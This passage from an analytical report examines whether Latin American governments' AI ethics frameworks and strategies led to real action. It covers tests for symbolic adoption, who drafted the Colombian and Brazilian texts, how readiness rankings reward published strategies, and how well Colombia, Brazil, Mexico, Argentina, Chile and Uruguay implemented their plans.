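Campaigners also have less information to use. The UN human rights treaties have committees that collect reports from governments, but most AI frameworks do not. Unlike prisoners beaten by the police, who know what was done to them, someone refused a benefit may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Without disclosure, NGOs may have no complaint to take up.

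Soft law can still matter. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite Daniel Thomas's research on the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political rather than legal agreement in which the Soviet bloc and Western states agreed to respect human rights. The communist governments largely treated their promises as empty, but dissidents formed groups to monitor compliance and quoted the text to their rulers. However, the dissidents had support from foreign governments and a large international movement, and few people who campaign about algorithms have comparable support.

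The argument that officials gain from a framework holds up best in the comparison, because they can use one without going to court. A procurement officer can cite a framework when asking a supplier for documents, if a superior will back the request. Unfortunately, the shield effect also holds up, because a government can point to its principles whenever somebody asks for a binding law.

### Five tests

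Research on ceremony and on treaties suggests five questions to ask about any step that a government takes after publishing a framework, such as adding a clause to its contracts or opening a register:

1. Was the step costly?
2. Did it come after the framework?
3. Do the documents behind it cite the framework?
4. Did it survive a change of government?
5. Would it have happened anyway?

**Cost** matters because a government that only wants to look good has little reason to do more than appearances require. Doing more can mean spending money, cancelling a project, quarrelling with a supplier or risking that journalists will find something embarrassing in a register. The government itself has to bear these burdens. The Solomon Islands courthouse was expensive, but an international mission built it. Expense alone also doesn't show that an institution works, since a showpiece can cost just as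 much.

**Timing** is the easiest test to apply but, like the sources of a text, it can only rule out an effect. A register that opened a year after the framework may have been in preparation for three years, so the relevant date is when officials decided to create it, not when the minister announced it.

**Citation** connects the step to the framework, but how much it shows depends on where it appears. A mention in a regulation's preamble is easy to add, so it is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the operative part requires suppliers to meet a named principle, or if an official's memorandum gives the framework as the reason for rejecting a bid. A missing citation does not prove that the framework had no effect, since officials can absorb an idea and forget where they found it.

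**Survival** under a new minister shows whether a practice has become routine or was a predecessor's personal project. A new minister gains little credit from continuing a predecessor's initiative and can easily let it lapse. A document can survive because nobody bothers to repeal it, so a framework passes this test only if the practice continues, with staff, a budget and new decisions. Failure is harder to interpret, since an incoming government may abolish a practice because it was having an effect.

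**The counterfactual**, what would have happened without the framework, is the only one of the five that directly concerns effect. The best evidence comes from comparing the country with similar countries that had no framework, agencies the framework covered with those it did not, or outcomes after it appeared with the earlier trend. The fragile result on treaty ratification shows how much a finding can depend on allowing for wider trends.

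A step can pass the other four tests and still fail the counterfactual test, for example when a ministry cites the framework to justify something a court had already ordered. Even a real change in conduct may not help the people the principles are supposed to protect.

### A worked example

Some evidence deserves far more weight than the rest, and a little arithmetic shows why. All the numbers here are invented.

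Suppose that 100 governments adopted a framework sincerely and 100 did so only for show. Of the sincere governments, 95 publish ethics language in their AI strategies and 40 make an ethics clause mandatory in their contracts. Of those that adopted it for show, 90 publish ethics language and 5 make the clause mandatory. A government picked at random from the 200 has a 50% chance of being sincere. That chance rises to about 51% if we find ethics language in its strategy, and to about 89% if we find a mandatory clause in its contracts.

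| What we find (invented numbers) | Sincere governments | Symbolic governments | Chance that the government is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics language in its strategy | 95 | 90 | 95 of 185, or 51% |
| A mandatory contract clause | 40 | 5 | 40 of 45, or 89% |
| No mandatory contract clause | 60 | 95 | 60 of 155, or 39% |

The ethics language barely changes the estimate because almost every government publishes it, including 95 of the sincere ones and 90 of the symbolic ones, a ratio of about 1.06. The clause changes the estimate much more, because 40 sincere governments have it and only 5 symbolic ones do, a ratio of 8. A missing clause is only moderate evidence of symbolism, since 60 of the sincere governments also lack one and may not have the staff to write and enforce it.

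The result also depends on how many governments are sincere to begin with. If only one in five were, finding the clause would raise the chance that a government is sincere from 20% to 67%, while finding the ethics language would raise it only to 21%.

Having many documents does not make up for weak evidence in each one. Twenty documents, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would together favour sincerity by about three to one if they were independent. But the same office may have written them all, copying from the first, in which case the other nineteen add almost nothing.

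The calculation tests for sincerity, and testing for effect requires a separate calculation. If a procurement law already required the clause in every contract, governments would include it whether or not they had published a framework. The ratio would then be 1, and finding the clause would not help determine whether the framework had any effect.

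## Who wrote the Latin American frameworks and how much was copied

Researchers have compared national AI strategies by their themes, vocabulary and match with the OECD's principles. These comparisons are too coarse to find copied passages. There is better evidence of contact between governments and their outside sources, at least for Colombia, where a regional development bank commissioned the first draft.

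### What the texts have in common

In the largest comparison, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 states for national AI strategies and found that 95 had one. They excluded strategies that were not public or not in English and counted updated versions separately, which left 74 documents. They read these to build a list of recurring goals, approaches and principles, then reread them, copied out the passages that supported each item, and recorded whether the item was present (1) or absent (0).

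The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, gives the chance that two strategies picked at random both contain the item.

| Item | Strategies that contain it (of 74) | Chance that a random pair shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 92% |
| Ethical AI use | 68 | 84% |
| Building national capacity, as a goal | 61 | 68% |
| Becoming an AI leader, as a goal | 59 | 63% |
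| Human rights, as a goal | 23 | 9% |
| National security, as a goal | 15 | 4% |

A shared commitment to ethical AI is almost no evidence that one strategy influenced another. A shared human rights goal would be better evidence because it is rare, although the count of human rights goals is low partly because Faveri and Bhasin coded human rights principles separately. Fewer than 35 strategies include human dignity, or diversity and inclusion, among their principles, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin see a risk of ethics washing in this gap between general and specific commitments, although they studied only what governments wrote.

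They also find that strategies converged faster after 2020. That claim is weaker because, as they acknowledge, they added up items by year of publication, and the number of strategies per year ranged from 3 to 18.

The study provides little evidence on Latin America. Its English-only rule should have excluded the strategies of Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, which the appendix lists as Spanish-language documents. That would leave Brazil, Mexico and Peru. But the text reports 11 exclusions for language, while the appendix marks 20 strategies as non-English, so a few non-English strategies may have stayed in. Faveri and Bhasin report no separate results for Latin America because they looked only at regions with a joint AI strategy.

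Of those regions, Africa had the closest match between national strategies and the regional one. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments with few AI specialists relied on the African Union's text, which would fit Weyland's finding that countries with little pension expertise copied Chile most closely. But Mauritius and Egypt published their strategies years before the African Union adopted its own in 2024.

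In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, Singh, Dua and Shehu identified the themes with latent Dirichlet allocation, a computer method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It treats each group as a topic and each document as a mixture of topics. Because the results depend on settings such as the number of topics, the researchers built thousands of models and merged the results into 18 topics. The study covered 53 countries, the European Union and six UN or UN-associated organisations.

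One topic, the move from digital to AI infrastructure, is prominent in all seven Latin American countries in this comparison, and also in Spain and Turkey. Its vocabulary includes labour, start-ups and inclusion. Mexico fits less well because its strongest topic, on discrimination, freedom of expression and indigenous rights, is prominent in no other country. UNESCO's main topic appears only in France. Singh and colleagues conclude that top-down influence from the UN and other international organisations "is not apparent" in national AI plans.

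This is weak evidence against the influence of the ethics texts, for three reasons. The OECD was not among the organisations they analysed. They merged all of UNESCO's documents into one, and the resulting topic is mostly about journalism and the media, so the comparison barely tests the Recommendation on ethics. UNESCO's members adopted that Recommendation in November 2021, by which time all seven countries had already published or drafted their first strategies.

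The Latin American cluster may also owe something to language. Singh and his colleagues note that one of its typical words is "axis", a translation of *eje*, which Spanish-speaking planners use for the main headings of a plan. A program that counts words will rate plans as more similar if they are laid out in the same way. Turkey is also in the cluster, which shows that countries can share a topic without any obvious contact. The clusters may be signs that states are learning from one another, as Singh takes them to be in *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026), but the method can't distinguish learning from a common template or a common problem.

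The comparison with the OECD's principles comes from the OECD itself, in its 2022 review with CAF, the regional development bank. According to the OECD's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, Latin American governments that wrote their own principles mostly covered the same topics as the OECD, in more detail and with local priorities. The review credits each country with something of its own under the OECD's first principle, on inclusive growth and well-being:

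- Uruguay wanted AI to complement human activity and add value to it.
- Mexico wanted agencies to measure the impact of their systems.
- Peru planned a dedicated unit to monitor and promote ethical use.
- Colombia protected the rights of children and adolescents.
- Chile stressed the environment, work across disciplines and the global reach of AI.

The OECD's first principle already includes augmenting human capabilities and protecting natural environments, so Uruguay's and Chile's additions partly give more weight to ideas in the original. Mexico's impact measurement, Peru's unit and Colombia's addition of children's rights are better evidence of local choice.

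The OECD annex that matches documents to principles has a different weakness. It includes data protection laws from countries with no AI principles, such as Barbados and Panama. The review relates such laws to developments like Europe's data protection regulation. Brazil passed its data protection law nine months before the OECD adopted its AI principles. If a law that predates the principles can match them, a match can't show where a text came from.

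### Who drafted the documents

Colombia's framework has the best-documented authorship. CAF's directorate for digital innovation commissioned the August 2020 draft on behalf of the Presidency, and Guío Español wrote it as a CAF consultant while affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. CAF supervised the work as part of its programme on responsible AI in Latin American governments. The draft carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official views of the government or CAF.

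Guío Español was open about borrowing. He argued that Colombia did not need to start from zero and that ignoring existing principles would be inefficient. He thought the real challenge was to select the principles that met the country's needs and work out what they would mean there. Under the draft, Colombia could propose a principle of its own, but only after a thorough study of the international material had shown that it needed one.

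Colombia's framework also borrowed from sources other than the OECD, and comparing it only with the OECD's text would miss most of these borrowings. Guío Español took his definition of data ethics from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, a list of six ethical challenges from the French data protection authority, and an account of algorithmic harm from the Web Foundation, a non-profit.

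The government then took public comments on three drafts, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America*, a study by Hernández, Canales and de Souza (2022) for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales. The Presidency first gave the public eight days to comment on the August draft, then extended the deadline to 15 September. It took comments on a second version from 28 February to 30 March 2021 and on a third in May and June. It launched the final text on 12 October 2021, although the framework is often dated to March of that year.

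The principles, the part of Colombia's framework most like other frameworks, barely changed during this process. The draft had ten, and the final version has nine because it combines transparency and explanation. The tools changed more. The OECD lists fourteen in the draft, including algorithm auditing and personal data stores, neither of which is a separate tool in the final version. The final version instead has a dashboard on which public bodies would report how they apply ethics in their AI projects. This is the most demanding part of the framework, and it was added after the consultant's first draft, which listed neither a dashboard nor a register. Guío Español stayed on as drafter, so we can't credit the change to officials or to the public.

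In a 2022 review, the OECD and CAF recommended Colombia's framework as "a good example in the region". CAF had an interest in the framework because it had commissioned the draft two years earlier.

Brazil also hired a specialist consultant, according to Hernández and colleagues, and then compared its plans with those of other countries. It held an online consultation from December 2019 to March 2020, in which 110 participants made 972 comments. Individuals sent 521 of these, companies 194, civil society groups 150, academics 103 and government bodies four.

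It is hard to tell what the comments achieved, because the ministry published them without explaining which it had accepted or why. Hernández and her colleagues consulted two participants. One believed that the strategy had taken up a suggestion on regional cooperation. The other had wanted AI systems to be judged against human rights, but found that the strategy relied on ethical standards instead. The difference matters because people can take a violation of their rights to court, whereas an ethical standard usually leaves the decision with the organisation that uses the system.

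Chile and Uruguay have the best claim to strategies of their own. Pomares reports in *AI Governance in Latin America* (2025) that both strategies came out of long and varied consultations, and that later governments adjusted but kept them. Pomares suggests that the consultations may have helped the strategies survive by giving people outside the government a stake in them. That is plausible, but Chile and Uruguay are also richer than the other countries, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of consultation from that of wealth. Hernández and her colleagues examined four consultations, including those in Chile and Uruguay. They concluded that, overall, governments had made an effort but relied on basic methods such as online forms and email, did little to include marginalised groups, and left no way to trace what became of a comment.

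### The international organisations

Four international programmes come up repeatedly in accounts of the region's AI policies. They offered advice, money for consultants, ready-made tools and praise, though not always to the same governments.

CAF and the OECD went furthest in asking for frameworks. Their joint review (OECD/CAF, 2022) urged countries without a national ethical framework to write one "in alignment with the OECD AI Principles" and with their own context and norms. It also suggested that governments consider help from the OECD, CAF or the Inter-American Development Bank in preparing a regional strategy. It recommended that a strategy have measurable goals, deadlines, named people in charge, monitoring and funding. A separate recommendation was that governments concentrate on carrying out their existing commitments.

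**The Inter-American Development Bank**, the region's other big development lender, started its fAIr LAC programme in 2019 to promote responsible AI with guides, self-assessments and pilot projects. To argue for Colombia's framework, Guío Español quotes a 2020 report by the bank's staff. The report said, based on an international ranking, that Latin America had no coherent approach to AI policy and no defined ethical standards. It cited Colombia, with its CONPES 3975, as an example of a government starting to fix this.

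The World Economic Forum opened affiliated technology centres with local partners in Medellín in 2019 and São Paulo in 2020. These centres mostly worked on pilot projects. The acknowledgements in Colombia's draft list CAF and the Presidency but not the Forum, so the Forum's presence in the country is not evidence that it shaped the text.

**UNESCO** came later with its Readiness Assessment Methodology, a structured review of a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. The review is meant to help governments find gaps and UNESCO decide what support to offer. For UNESCO's *Colombia* (2025), three consultants carried out the assessment and wrote the report under the supervision of UNESCO's AI ethics unit. The Presidency coordinated the collection of information. The science and technology ministries and the planning department reviewed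 the text, and four other public bodies supplied information.

UNESCO's Colombian assessment is more useful than another set of principles. It recommends indicators for ethical AI adoption, monitoring of existing policies, and an update of the 2012 data protection law. In the foreword, UNESCO calls light regulation insufficient, which is a firmer position than most of the region's own documents take. It also says that Colombia already had a national AI policy, so that policy can't have come from the published report. In Chile, however, UNESCO published its assessment in 2023 and the government revised its AI policy in May 2024, so the assessment could have influenced the revision.

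In the *Montevideo Declaration* (2024), governments jointly commended UNESCO's methodology, expressed interest in applying it throughout the region, and stressed the usefulness of a CAF guide to designing AI policy. UNESCO and CAF had strongly supported the ministerial meetings that produced the declaration, as Pomares notes, and they also backed the 2026 summit in Santo Domingo, according to the OECD. The declaration is therefore a sign of good relations between governments and these organisations rather than independent evidence that the tools work.

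The consultancy Technopolis Group, which has studied the region for Canada's International Development Research Centre, is more critical. It argues that governments too often treat international principles as templates because little else is available, and that Latin American countries adopt such guidelines faster than they adapt them. It supports this with a general account of weak coordination and scarce expertise rather than a comparison of texts. Colombia's draft partly supports this argument, since Guío Español started from what was available, but he had plenty to choose from.

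### How rankings reward documents

Governments also have a reason to publish that doesn't depend on any adviser. Several organisations rank countries on AI, and some give a country credit as soon as it publishes a strategy.

The Government AI Readiness Index, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, is the easiest to work through. In the 2024 edition a country's score was the average of three pillars, which covered government, technology, and data and infrastructure. The government pillar was the average of four dimensions. One of these, called "vision", depended entirely on whether the country had a national AI strategy. A published strategy earned 100 on that dimension and no strategy earned 0, so publishing one was worth

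100 ÷ 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 8.3 points

on the overall score out of 100. Pomares gives the region's average that year as 43 and the leader's, the United States, as 87. A government without a strategy could therefore close almost a fifth of a gap of that size by publishing one. To gain the same 8.3 points from technology, it would have had to raise its score on the whole technology pillar by 25 points, which takes years of spending on research and skills.

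A ministry that ignored its strategy would have earned the same 8.3 points on that dimension of the index as one that carried it out. The scoring is defensible because the index was meant to measure readiness, and a government with a plan is probably readier than one without.

The Latin American AI Index, from Chile's national AI centre, covers the region in more detail. Its 2024 edition divided countries into pioneers, adopters and explorers. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay were pioneers, and Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Peru were adopters. According to Technopolis Group, the 2025 edition credits the same three pioneers with updating their strategies and adopting good governance. The ranking matches other evidence about which governments kept working on AI, so it may well measure something real, although it still counts an updated strategy as an achievement.

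The 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest to distinguishing promises from action, because it gave separate scores to government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state groups. One of its main conclusions was that AI governance does not by itself lead to responsible AI. Most Central and South American countries scored around 25 out of 100, according to Pomares. Nearly all the larger ones had a strategy by then, so a strategy alone was not enough for a high score.

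The best evidence that any of this influenced governments is the passage in Colombia's draft framework. Inter-American Development Bank staff used the 2019 Oxford Insights index to argue that the region lacked ethical standards, and Guío Español then quoted them in the draft, which proposed standards for Colombia. This shows that a ranking was used to justify a framework, but not that Colombia would have gone without one otherwise, since CONPES 3975 had already committed the government to writing it.

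Pomares also reports that governments published or announced twelve new AI strategies in 2024, three times as many as the year before, and that more than half came from low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Most rich countries already had a strategy, so new ones were likely to come from poorer countries anyway, though rankings may also have encouraged those countries.

### Which explanation fits each country

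These records show no sign of coercion, and no lender appears to have demanded an ethics framework as a condition of a loan. The organisations involved relied on advice, paid consultants and approval, and the seven governments responded differently.

**Colombia** fits deliberate transfer best. It learned about the problem from other countries and emulated them in choosing a remedy. The draft framework gives a practical reason to act, citing unfair and discriminatory AI abroad in justice, policing and finance, but it offers no comparable evidence that ethical principles had prevented such harm anywhere. Guío Español also presented the framework as necessary regardless of the global trend, so he was aware of the suspicion that Colombia was just following it. Ambition to join the OECD is a poor explanation for the framework, since Colombia had become a member in April 2020, four months before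 the draft. That ambition may have had more to do with CONPES 3975, which the government approved while Colombia's accession was pending.

**Peru** sent the first draft of its strategy to the OECD for review in May 2021. It may have wanted expert advice, or it may have wanted approval, since it had been seeking OECD membership for years. The planned ethics unit suggests sincerity, because it would have cost money and is not part of the OECD's principles. Even so, emulation of the OECD seems slightly more likely to explain the draft. Pomares found that the government did not develop that strategy further. Peru has since approved a new one for 2026–2030, according to the OECD's page on the *Declaración de Santiago para promover una inteligencia artificial ética en América Latina*.

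**Brazil** searched seriously for information, using a consultant and comparing other countries' plans. It seems to have learned from this search in the economic parts of its 2021 strategy. On ethics, it endorsed the international vocabulary but put off deciding what the terms meant. In the strategy, it promised to develop ethical principles but did not set them out, and the OECD noted the following year that it had not yet released them. Brazil had also applied to join the OECD.

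**Argentina** provides the least evidence. Its 2019 plan has a cross-cutting theme called "Ethics and Regulation", which promises AI that respects rights and is transparent, unbiased and open to audit, but the plan does not define an ethical framework. It uses international vocabulary with little local detail, which is consistent with emulation, but the government finished the plan shortly before leaving office and could also have run out of time to add more.

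Mexico wrote its principles before the OECD did, with help from Britain. Oxford Insights and a Mexican consultancy, C Minds, wrote the report behind Mexico's 2018 strategy, and the British embassy paid for it. Oxford Insights also ranked governments, including Mexico's, on their readiness for AI. Its involvement resembles what DiMaggio and Powell called normative pressure, in which professionals carry the same idea of good practice from one client to the next. Singh and his colleagues detected an emphasis on discrimination and indigenous rights, which suggests that the Mexican side also shaped the content.

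**Uruguay** comes closest to localisation. Its e-government agency wrote the country's first strategy for AI in public administration, and the strategy's nine principles applied to work the agency already coordinated. Uruguay had not signed the OECD's principles and was not seeking to join the organisation, so it had less to gain from OECD approval than Peru or Brazil did.

It is harder to judge how much **Chile** copied. It had been an OECD member since 2010 and signed the OECD principles as a member, so some alignment was likely whatever Chileans said in the consultation. The consultation is still the best evidence of localisation in Chile, because it took time and gave outsiders a chance to object, but there is no record of the government changing a principle in response to an objection.

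## Whether governments carried out their own plans

Principles rarely set deadlines for governments, but action plans often do. Colombia's record is the easiest in the region to check, because its plans consist of numbered tasks, each with a responsible agency. Brazil's strategy was much vaguer, but the country's audit court and Senate have both examined that strategy. Mexico and Argentina changed governments soon after publishing their plans and did little more with them, while Chile and Uruguay kept theirs through several elections.

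### Colombia's first plan

Colombia's planning department, technology ministry and Presidency jointly wrote CONPES's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), usually known as CONPES 3975. One part contained 21 actions to prepare the country for AI and related technologies.

When President Iván Duque's term ended in 2022, the Departamento Nacional de Planeación, the planning department, wrote handover reports. Its *Informe sectorial del balance de cierre de gestión* (2022) gives the status of the technology sector's actions in the second half of 2021, using data from the government's own tracking system. Eight of those actions came from CONPES 3975.

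| No. | Action | Status in late 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Coordinate business transformation centres, data centres of excellence and digital laboratories | Up to date |
| 1.4 | Propose draft rules on new technologies and business models to the private sector | Up to date |
| 1.14 | Run a survey to measure digital transformation | Up to date |
| 2.9 | Develop digital laboratories for strategic industries | Up to date |
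| 2.19 | Carry out a plan to promote technology for public problems | Up to date |
| 4.2 | Develop standards for inclusive AI systems | Late |
| 4.7 | Try out AI in public services and decisions | Late |
| 4.18 | Create the state's data infrastructure | Late |

"Up to date" refers to the ministry's progress reports, not to whether it had finished the work. The planning department also picked out five fully completed actions from all the sector's CONPES commitments, and none of them came from CONPES 3975.

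All three late actions belong to the AI part of the plan (actions with numbers beginning with 4), and none of the other five do. If three of the eight had fallen behind at random, the chance of it being these three would have been 1 in 56, or about 2%. This is weak evidence, because the odds were calculated after the pattern was noticed and there are only eight actions. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. The actions on schedule were mostly surveys, plans and coordination, which a ministry can largely do with its own staff, while building a shared data infrastructure or putting AI into a public service requires other agencies to change how they work.

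The late standards are the most relevant to ethics. The ministry was supposed to identify the groups that AI might marginalise in Colombia and set requirements for including them at each stage of a system's design. This would have turned a principle of fairness into requirements developers could follow. The work needed expertise and consultation, but not expensive equipment.

The Departamento Nacional de Planeación credits the technology sector with meeting more than 88.7% of its targets in the national development plan. For example, the ministry had connected all 170 municipalities that the government had prioritised after the peace agreement, and the government had moved 43 heavily used administrative procedures online. Across all the CONPES documents in the comparison, 48 of the sector's 64 actions were up to date. At that rate, six of the eight actions in CONPES 3975 would be up to date,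 and five were. The plan as a whole therefore did about as well as others, but the AI part of it did worse.

An agency can keep up with its tasks without reaching the goal, as the work on data infrastructure shows. Under an earlier policy on big data, the ministry was responsible for six actions, including training courses, networking events and a study of skills, and all six were up to date. Under CONPES 3975, the ministry then had to create the data infrastructure that the big data policy was meant to produce, and that action was late.

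One action on schedule seems to have produced mainly another document. MinTIC's *Plan de Fomento*, which the ministry wrote under CONPES 3975, is probably the promotion plan in action 2.19. The ministry justifies it by the need to train officials and encourage a culture of innovation in public management. Writing the plan may have been worthwhile, but the original action was to carry it out, and a ministry can write a plan without doing that.

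The handover report covers only three of the 21 actions in the AI part, too few to calculate a completion rate for the whole. The ministry also had another year to catch up. However, the next government's own AI policy included work on public data, inclusion and AI in public bodies, the subjects of the three late actions. The council also described the state's use of shared data and public bodies' adoption of AI as low, though the subjects may have returned because the technology had moved on.

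### What Colombia had still not done by 2025

In *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), or CONPES 4144, the Colombian government council CONPES credits the 2019 plan with improving the general conditions for digital technology. It also says that the plan ended in 2022 and that Colombia still had little capacity to develop and use AI ethically.

The council says Colombia had no tools to encourage organisations to apply the mechanisms in its 2021 Ethical Framework, or to verify or measure whether they did. The government therefore could not say how many public bodies had used them. Agencies could enter information on the framework's dashboard, but this did not give the government a way to check whether they had used the mechanisms.

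According to the CONPES account, some of the framework's contents appear in one binding rule, a 2022 decree on digital transformation in public bodies. This is better evidence than a mention in another strategy, because a decree has legal force. But three years later the council found that there was still no means of verification, so the decree does not seem to have solved the problem.

Colombia also lacked an office clearly in charge. The 2019 plan did not specifically address how to govern AI. In 2023 the government set up a working group of the Presidency, the planning department, the technology and science ministries, and the foreign ministry, but no formal instrument defined its powers or its place among other bodies. That year, a decree also changed the structure and responsibilities of the committees that had coordinated digital policy, including one that the OECD had singled out in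 its research on how countries implement AI policy. The council concluded that Colombia should set up bodies with clear authority to coordinate the ethical use of AI and promote ways of checking it.

This admission is unusually strong evidence because the government had little to gain from making it. A new administration has a motive to criticise the last one, and planners must describe a problem before they can ask for money to fix it. But the council also criticised the working group, which dated from the new administration's own time in office.

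UNESCO's October 2025 assessment reached similar conclusions. It recommended consolidating AI governance bodies across the branches of the state and between national and local government. It also called for more training for officials and noted that Colombia's investment in research was below the regional level. The planning department and two of the ministries behind CONPES 4144 reviewed the UNESCO consultants' text, so its conclusions are not fully independent of the council's.

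The new plan is larger than the old one, with 106 actions to 2030 at a total cost of about 479 billion pesos. That was roughly $115 million at the exchange rate of the time, or an average of just over $1 million per action. The technology and science ministries lead the plan. Its drafters held more than 15 workshops with 150 representatives of different sectors, who produced over 200 proposals. One line of action is to develop ways of verifying that public and private organisations apply ethical principles, the task the 2021 framework had left undone.

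But the CONPES figure is an indicative cost, and agencies still have to find the money in their annual budgets. A plan with 106 actions also lets a government report steady progress while the harder ones remain undone, as happened in 2021.

Public education seems to be moving fastest, judging by the technology ministry's own list of achievements. MinTIC's *Avances y Logros TIC* (2026) counts 3.4 million instances of AI awareness-raising through the CiberPAZ project, in all 32 departments, and more than a million people trained in digital skills. The ministry does not present these as results of CONPES 4144. Some of the people reached may have learned something useful, but these figures don't show whether any ministry has checked its own algorithms, and public education is much easier to count than such checks.

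President Gustavo Petro, whose government approved CONPES 4144, left office in August 2026. His successor inherited more than four years of it.

### Brazil's strategy and its auditors

Brazil's science ministry issued the Brazilian AI Strategy in April 2021 and amended it that July. The federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), was already studying how the federal government used AI. It sent a questionnaire to 293 public organisations, interviewed managers and experts, and made the strategy's progress one of its audit questions.

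The auditors had trouble finding people who could answer their questions. In 2020, midway through the president's term, the government had recreated a separate communications ministry. Several of the officials drafting the strategy had moved there from the science ministry, so the people who knew the strategy best were no longer working together when it was published.

TCU closed the survey with its *Acórdão Nº 1139/2022* (2022). The court's summary of the decision lists three follow-up tasks: regular reviews of how mature federal bodies are in using AI, a method for auditing algorithms, and an evaluation of how the government was implementing the strategy.

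The first stage of the evaluation, TCU's *Primeira etapa do acompanhamento da Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, looked mainly at whether proposed AI laws might hinder the strategy. This was a reasonable question, because the strategy's aims included both removing barriers to innovation and drawing up ethical principles, and a strict law could hinder the first while helping the second. But it doesn't cover what the ministry had done with the strategy. In its ruling, the court published the findings and closed the file (TCU, 2024).

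Brazil's federal government launched a new AI plan in 2024, under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The main change was funding, with about R$23 billion (roughly $4 billion) planned for 2024–2028. This total includes public and private credit and company contributions as well as government spending, so it is not comparable with a ministry's budget. The plan has five parts: computing infrastructure, training, public services, business innovation, and support for regulation and governance. About R$13.8 billion is for business innovation and about R$103 million, less than 0.5% of the total, is for regulation and governance. A small share was to be expected because writing rules costs far less than building supercomputers, but a government that intended to check its AI systems across the whole federal administration would probably need more.

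The most detailed review of both documents is Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), prepared for the Senate's science committee in December. Its rapporteur, Senator Marcos Pontes, was science minister when the ministry issued the 2021 strategy. He was assessing his own strategy alongside a later government's plan, which makes the criticism of the strategy more credible than the praise.

The evaluation draws on official documents and on public hearings held in 2025, and applies nine criteria. It rates the policy as partly meeting eight of them, and as falling short on risk management. "Partly" covers a lot of ground here. Monitoring received that rating although the evaluators found no formal set of progress indicators, no timetable for measuring anything, and no clear assignment of who should collect and check the data. Their other findings are just as basic:

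- Nobody had published a table of the budget lines that make up the policy, with the amounts authorised and spent each year.
- The government had no public way of linking spending to what the plan delivered.
- No document named the body that answers for the results.
- They found no regular progress reports and no record of incidents or how agencies had dealt with them.
- The state had too few AI specialists and no national programme to train more, although Brazilian universities have many.

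Neither the Senate nor anyone else can readily find out how much of Brazil's policy the government has carried out, but that doesn't prove the government did nothing. Meyer and Rowan listed vague goals and missing data on results among the signs of decoupling, and Brazil's policy had both. But an overstretched or inattentive ministry would be likely to produce the same gaps.

The Senado Federal evaluation does identify one clear achievement, Brazil's ten applied AI research centres, which it calls one of the most tangible results of the strategy. The science ministry created them with São Paulo's research foundation and the country's internet steering committee, and they work on subjects such as health, farming and cybersecurity. However, the centres have operated since 2020, and the ministry published the strategy in 2021. The strategy may have helped the network to grow or keep its funding,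 but it can't have been the reason for starting it.

For health data, the evaluators recommend learning from a US programme that paid hospitals when they showed they were using electronic records, for example to prescribe or exchange information, rather than just for buying the software. Brazil could similarly pay states and municipalities when they show better results for patients. This would address the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described, because states and municipalities could not earn the money by completing a procedure. Paying for results would also require baselines and indicators, which the AI policy does not yet have.

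### Mexico and Argentina after elections

Mexico's 2018 strategy had very little time. President Enrique Peña Nieto's government presented it in March 2018, about three months before a presidential election and eight months before the end of his term. The strategy that came out of the British-funded consultants' report was short, with five lines of action:

1. create an AI subcommittee within the government's commission on electronic government
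2. map how industry and government were using AI
3. take a leading role in international forums such as the OECD
4. consult the public on the consultants' recommendations
5. work with experts and citizens so that the effort would continue under the next administration

The drafters evidently foresaw the danger in an election year. But a subcommittee belongs to the executive, so a new president can stop convening it. Officials told reviewers from the OECD and CAF that much of the digital government work stopped after Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office in December 2018. His government also cut administrative spending, so it is hard to separate the effect of new leaders from that of smaller budgets.

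Some of the people involved continued the work outside the government. IA2030Mx, a coalition that included C Minds, published its own national AI agenda in 2020. Mexico did not have a new central office for digital policy until January 2025, when President Claudia Sheinbaum's digital transformation agency began work.

Argentina has followed a similar pattern twice. Mauricio Macri's government finished its AI plan in 2019, shortly before handing over to Alberto Fernández, whose government did not take it up. Fernández's officials issued non-binding ethical principles in June 2023, six months before Javier Milei replaced him. In July 2024 Milei's security ministry created a unit to use AI in preventing and investigating crime, including by predicting future offences. Ethical principles should make a difference to a project like this, but the ministry had no obligation to apply the 2023 principles.

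In both countries, officials published plans that the next government would be left to carry out. They may have done so to look active or to bind their successors, or because a plan begun in the middle of a term takes until the end of it to write. The new government had no part in writing the plan and would have earned little credit for completing it.

### Chile and Uruguay after elections

Chile and Uruguay also changed governments, and in both countries power passed between rival parties. Sebastián Piñera's government published Chile's AI policy and action plan in 2021. Gabriel Boric, a left-wing opponent of Piñera, took office in March 2022, and his government issued a revised policy in May 2024. Chile's policy therefore survived a change of government better than Mexico's or Argentina's, because the second government revised it instead of just leaving it in place. José Antonio Kast became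 president in March 2026, so responsibility for the policy has again passed to a government from a different side of politics.

Chile's most visible completed project is its national AI centre, CENIA, which began work in 2021 with public funding. It produces the Latin American AI Index and has led the development of Latam-GPT, a language model built with partners across the region. The centre and the policy took shape at about the same time, so the policy should not be credited with creating it. Like Brazil's research centres, CENIA adds to the country's AI capacity but does not by itself make ministries follow ethical principles.

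Uruguay had the most stable arrangement. AGESIC, its e-government agency, wrote the first strategy under one government, kept responsibility for AI under the next, and led the work on the strategy for 2024–2030. A 2023 law made the agency responsible for designing the national strategy. When Yamandú Orsi's government took over in March 2025, it inherited both the new strategy and the people who had prepared it. This continuity makes completion more likely but does not guarantee it, since an agency can also keep an ineffective plan going for years.

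### Cases from Africa and Asia

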